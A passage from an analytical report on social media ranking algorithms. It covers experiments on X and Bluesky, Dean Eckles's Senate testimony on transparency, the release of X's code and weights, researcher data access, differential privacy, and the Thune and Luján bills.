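| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The significant effects were small by the usual convention, but some are noticeable as percentages. For example, about 25 percent of those who switched to the algorithm called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

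The content of the feeds may explain why opinion moved to the right. A browser extension collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. The algorithmic feed contained about 20 percent more conservative posts and 3 percent more liberal ones. It had 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organizations.

This is compatible with the Meta study, which found no effect on political attitudes. The Meta study only removed the algorithm, and removing it had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either. Neither study found a change in partisanship or hostility between parties. On X, opinions about policies and current events changed among people who were newly given the algorithm, and the Meta study had no such group. Its result therefore can't rule out that Facebook's algorithm had influenced people's politics before the study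 began.

Gauthier and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by other researchers that did change how people felt about the other party. These researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's algorithmic feed. They targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once.

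### Do new follows outlast the algorithm?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. At the end of the experiment, 11.7 percent of those who had switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, against 8.0 percent of those who had stayed chronological. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. The researchers argue that people keep following such accounts after they leave the algorithmic feed, so their opinions don't move back.

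The experiment supports the first half of this explanation better than the second, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and later off again. The evidence that people keep following the same accounts comes from users who already had the algorithm on when the study began and then moved to the chronological feed. Seven weeks later, the kinds of accounts they followed did not differ detectably from those followed by people who had kept the algorithm. New follows would probably last too, since keeping them takes no effort, but the experiment did not test this. The users who switched the algorithm on and those who switched it off had also chosen different feeds before the study. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference between their results, but the researchers could not rule out traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

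The researchers also found more direct evidence that the algorithm had changed what a chronological feed would show. For participants who ran the browser extension at the end, they compared the chronological feeds these people had or would have had. Conservative accounts supplied 60 percent more of the posts in that feed among people who had switched to the algorithm than among people who had kept the chronological feed. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the problem Lum and Lazovich simulated also occurs on a real platform.

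This supports Eckles's point about feedback, though here people followed new accounts instead of unfollowing an annoying relative. Part of the algorithm's influence carried over into the chronological feed, so a researcher who compared the two feeds at the end of the seven weeks would have underestimated the algorithm's effect.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling anyone. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how a team led by William Brady avoided this problem by building its own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. The team recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement,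 the second was chronological, and the third ranked posts lower if they came from very frequent posters or were likely to be toxic.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. The effect of the same kind of algorithm about doubled within a few weeks, which is a good reason to date any amplification figure. People with this feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The third feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than the engagement group did.

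Brady's team meant the engagement feed to resemble those of X and Meta, but it was their own version, and Bluesky's users lean left. The results are therefore better evidence of what ranking by engagement can do than of the effects of any company's algorithm.

The engagement feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. This is evidence that ordinary users don't always react strongly to a new ranking, at least within two months. It doesn't test Eckles's example of the politician, because a campaign would be unlikely to rewrite its posts for 2,000 people divided among three feeds.

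## Transparency, researcher access and the law

The public knows about Facebook's 2018 test of a chronological feed because someone leaked it, and about Twitter's experiment because the company chose to publish it. Eckles wanted lawmakers to make such evidence easier to get. But he doubted that every kind of transparency would help, and he preferred that lawmakers remove legal obstacles rather than order companies to hand over information.

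### Four things a company could disclose

| Disclosure | What outsiders could learn | What they still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Code | How the system gathers, scores and filters posts | How the prediction models behave, and often which settings the company uses |
| Weights | How the company trades off likes, replies, hides and survey answers | Which posts people end up seeing |
| A/B test results | What happened to users when the company changed the ranking | What would happen if everyone had the new ranking |
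| User data | What people saw and did | What they would have done with a different feed |

Eckles expected disclosing code to be the least useful form of transparency. In the hearing record published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote that a full ranking algorithm may be too complex for even its own engineers to understand, and that outsiders may be unable to run a variation of it. He thought that requiring companies to disclose only their algorithms might bring little benefit, and that lawmakers might reasonably drop the idea or ask for much more data as well.

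Eckles expected more from disclosing the weights used in ranking. When Senator Mike Lee of Utah asked how to reconcile transparency with trade secrets, Eckles answered that most of the valuable secrets are in the prediction models. He said that how a company uses the predictions is a managerial decision, which it can reveal without disclosing the model. He told Senator Thune that he didn't know whether Congress should mandate such disclosure, but that companies should be able to tell the public how much weight they put on clicks, survey answers and signs of regret.

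He also wanted companies to publish more A/B test results, including measures of harm. Google alone was running about 10,000 tests a year by 2016. If publication is voluntary, a company with thousands of results can release only the flattering ones. Eckles noted that Twitter had published an unflattering result, but when Luján asked how to encourage companies to test for harm to consumers, he said he didn't know. He did urge Fischer to protect A/B tests in her bill against "dark patterns", which are designs that trick people into clicking or buying.

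### What X's code reveals

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested code disclosure by examining the 2025 release of X's code, about 615,000 lines. Starting from the finished feed, they traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, setting aside code that the live system never reached. They then sorted the components by how much an outsider could inspect.

| What outsiders can see | Example |
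|---|---|
| The logic and the numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| The logic, but not the numbers in use | A penalty for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, with a default that X can override |
| Only a request to a hidden service or model | The component that attaches labels from Grok to each post |
| Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" content |

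The components that filter out posts and rank the rest fell into the last two groups. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The code also contained 36 references to settings that only the 2023 system used, which a reader could mistake for further gaps.

This supports Eckles's low expectations of code alone, although the code has had some use. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reconstructed the scoring stage of the 2023 system to study how false posts spread. X has also released more since the version that Bekavac and Mayer audited. In August 2026, it published the weights and the filters that limit who sees a post, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that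 users can now check whether X has restricted their own posts.

Outsiders still have to trust that the published code is the code X runs. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Do published weights help people game a feed?

Eckles's enthusiasm for disclosing ranking weights is in tension with his warning that people learn to game transparent rankings. As evidence for the warning, he cited WhatsApp campaigns that pushed hashtags onto Twitter's trending list during India's 2019 election. *Trend Alert* (Jakesch, Garimella et al., 2021), which Eckles co-wrote, studied 600 WhatsApp groups that supported the Bharatiya Janata Party, which won the election, and found that the campaigns produced hundreds of nationwide trends.

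Eckles told Luján he found it striking how easy this was. He wanted platforms to make some rankings more complex to account for coordinated activity, and to share information about campaigns that neither WhatsApp nor Twitter could see in full. He asked Congress or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to clarify what sharing they would allow. He also acknowledged that some of this coordination falls between real political participation and fake grassroots support.

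However, a trending list is unusually easy to manipulate. It counts tweets, which campaign members can write themselves, and a successful campaign puts its hashtag in front of a national audience. A feed like X's instead weights predictions of what each viewer will do. A thousand supporters can copy the link to a post, but this helps the post reach other viewers only if it raises the model's prediction that those viewers would copy the link too.

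People tried to use X's weights. On the day of the August release, Malk, an X user, told readers that sharing a link was worth 40 likes and that most people were wrong to chase likes. Two weeks later, Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026) explained the release to musicians and marketers. Advice followed the disclosure quickly, but these examples don't show whether it works.

The comparison with likes can also mislead. In August, a copied link had a weight of about 20 and a like about 0.5. Suppose a typical viewer has a 4 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 percent chance of copying its link. Each prediction then adds 0.02 points to the post's score, so the two matter equally. Weights therefore show less about a company's priorities than Eckles suggested, unless the company also reveals how likely each action usually is.

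Suppose a musician ends every post by asking readers to copy the link, and this raises the predicted chance of copying from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, which adds 0.04 points to the post's score. If the request also raises the chance of a "not interested" click by 0.07 percentage points, the penalty of about 56 points per click cancels the gain. People can learn what to aim for from published weights, but the weights give a campaign much less control than the trending list did. A company could also publish its weights while keeping its methods for detecting coordinated accounts secret. That would give Eckles most of what he wanted on both counts.

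A single release soon goes out of date, though. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* gives X's reply weight as 13.5 in the 2023 system and 5.0 in August 2026. Anyone studying older posts needs the weights that applied when people saw those posts.

### Protecting researchers and users

Researchers can study a platform without the company's help by auditing it with test accounts or volunteers' data, or by scraping, which means copying public posts automatically. Platforms often oppose these methods, and Facebook cut off researchers at New York University who were using volunteers' data to study disinformation. Eckles warned that researchers, their universities and even academic publishers faced the threat of claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Recent court rulings had been encouraging, but he wanted Congress to protect such work explicitly.

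For data that only companies hold, he wanted clear rules on how to share it without exposing users. He pointed to differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau uses. The method adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about whether any one person is in the data. Formally, a method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S:

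P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. A standard way to achieve this for a count of people who saw a false story is to add random noise, which shifts the count up or down by about 10 people on average. That hardly matters if 50,000 people saw the story, but it makes a count of 12 people in a small town almost useless. Eckles acknowledged that the technique can reduce data quality.

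Facebook used it to share data with screened researchers through a project called Social Science One, and the company had no right to approve what they published. Eckles considered this very promising. But some privacy groups argued that the sharing violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Facebook's settlement with the FTC. He wanted Congress to state which methods satisfy privacy law and to avoid new laws that discourage companies from keeping the data needed to study their algorithms.

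Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona asked Eckles how to define "researchers" so that only legitimate ones get data. Eckles distrusted the idea because credentials had not protected users in the past. Aleksandr Kogan, who used an app to collect Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had seemed to be a legitimate researcher. Earlier academic projects that the consultancy was imitating had distributed data that could identify people, presumably by accident. A narrow definition could also exclude journalists at commercial news companies, who do important work in the public interest.

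His argument shows that vetting people is not enough, though it may still be useful. A law can require checks on the applicant, the purpose and the privacy method together.

### Should the law require access?

González thought voluntary access had already failed. She told the senators that companies had repeatedly given researchers data and then withdrawn it "when the research starts to get real". In *Written Testimony of Jessica J. González* (2021), she asked Congress to protect whistleblowers and to make companies give researchers access and disclose harm as soon as they learned of it. She cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Facebook had known for years that 64 percent of people who joined extremist groups did so because of its own recommendations.

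Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut had heard executives from several platforms say they supported research, but he thought they meant research that they chose, by people they chose. Jackson added that researchers study whichever company gives them data, so the public learned a lot about Facebook and much less about YouTube or Reddit.

Eckles partly agreed. He told Blumenthal that when companies share private data, limits on the topics researchers can study may give the public a skewed view. But in his written answers he said there was "valuable space" between requiring companies to share data and discouraging it. He feared that a mandate without clear privacy methods could do harm.

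Removing barriers would help people who scrape posts or run test accounts. It would do little for people who need a company's unpublished A/B tests, because a company that expects bad publicity can refuse to share them. González and Blumenthal therefore have the stronger case on internal data. Eckles's privacy concerns are a reason to write a mandate carefully, but they don't justify having no mandate.

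On the day of the hearing, Klobuchar said that she and Senators Chris Coons and Rob Portman were introducing a bill to require access for outside researchers. The European Union has since made access a legal duty through its Digital Services Act, which covers platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, the act gives vetted researchers a right, under formal controls, to non-public data they need to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Platforms must also explain their main ranking criteria in plain language, and regulators can demand an account of how the systems work. The act doesn't specifically mention source code, but its access rule doesn't exclude it.

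### Changing a feed without the platform

Eckles's legal protections would also make it safer for researchers to run experiments using browser extensions. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how an extension can intercept the posts a platform sends, score them with the researchers' own model and reorder them. It can also remove posts, insert new ones or add survey questions.

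The experiment on X that changed how people felt about the other party used this method. It ran for ten days before the 2024 US presidential election with 1,256 people. A language model rated how anti-democratic each political post was. People who saw fewer anti-democratic posts felt less hostile towards the other party and, for a time, less angry and sad, while people who saw more became more hostile.

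The method lets researchers choose which change to test, whereas a company's published experiments reflect the company's priorities. But an extension can rearrange only the posts the platform delivers. X gathers about 1,700 posts before ranking them. If X sends only the top 100, an extension can move a hostile post down but can't raise a calmer one ranked 600th, unless the researchers find that post some other way.

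Piccardi and colleagues also say the method can't change the feeds of whole networks together. Researchers therefore can't use it to answer Eckles's main question about what would happen if everyone had a different ranking. For that, they still need a company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

### Thune's bill and the choice of feed

Eckles warned lawmakers not to assume that chronological feeds would be beneficial. Requiring or promoting them could increase spam and misinformation without directly helping users. He did see some benefits. For example, a choice of feeds could make it easier for outsiders to study the algorithm.

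Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act is milder than a requirement to use chronological feeds. The 2021 version covered platforms that collect data from more than a million users and take in over $50 million a year, according to *Thune, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency* (Office of Senator John Thune, 2021). These platforms would have to tell users that a secret algorithm selects or orders what they see, and let them switch to a version without it. The FTC could seek penalties for knowing violations. Thune argued that most people never chose a personalized feed and that platforms, which profit from keeping their attention, have little reason to tell them about it.

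Eckles's warning about spam applies less strongly to this bill because users could keep the ranked feed. His argument about strategic response is also weaker, since politicians would have little reason to rewrite their posts for the chronological feed if only a minority of users chose it, as on X. The bill could also help research, since audits of Twitter and the 2023 experiment on X depended on the company offering two feeds.

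A feed without a secret algorithm is harder to define. Thune's office gave Twitter's chronological timeline as an example, but that model doesn't transfer easily to TikTok. The EU's rule is more flexible, requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user. A list of the most popular videos could qualify, although Eckles saw campaigns manipulate popularity rankings in India.

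On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved Thune's bill as part of the Kids Online Safety Act (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune’s Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee*, 2026). The vote sent the package to the full Senate, but the House had passed its own version in June. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the House left out a duty for companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, which senators wanted. Thune's bill could therefore fail over a dispute that has little to do with algorithmic transparency. Critics of the package outside Congress include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote*, McKinney (2026) called the Kids Online Safety Act and three other bills before the committee "censorious and privacy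 invasive".

### Luján's bill and liability for amplification

Luján's Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act went further. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Luján argued that companies should answer for their own recommendations, and he wanted them to face consequences when their algorithms amplify content that contributes to terrorism or deprives people of their civil rights. Jackson praised the bill for focusing on how platforms spread content instead of on the content itself. González said courts had read Section 230 too broadly and should be able to review harm that a platform itself causes, by design or through negligence.

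Eckles opposed tying liability to amplification. In his written answers, he asked Congress to keep it clear that ranking posts does not make platforms broadly liable for them. Because the amount of amplification depends on the baseline used for comparison, he thought laws based on amplification might have undesirable consequences, "if they are workable at all".

A court could avoid the baseline problem by asking whether the platform recommended a post rather than how much extra reach it got. This rule fits Luján's reasoning better than a measure of amplification does. But a ranked feed recommends nearly everything in it, so the rule would expose a company to claims over a huge number of posts. The company might respond by removing lawful posts about terrorism, such as news reports, or by giving everyone a chronological feed to escape the rule. Victims would still have to show that the recommendation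 contributed to the attack, which is hard to prove when the attacker might have found the same material through a friend or a search.
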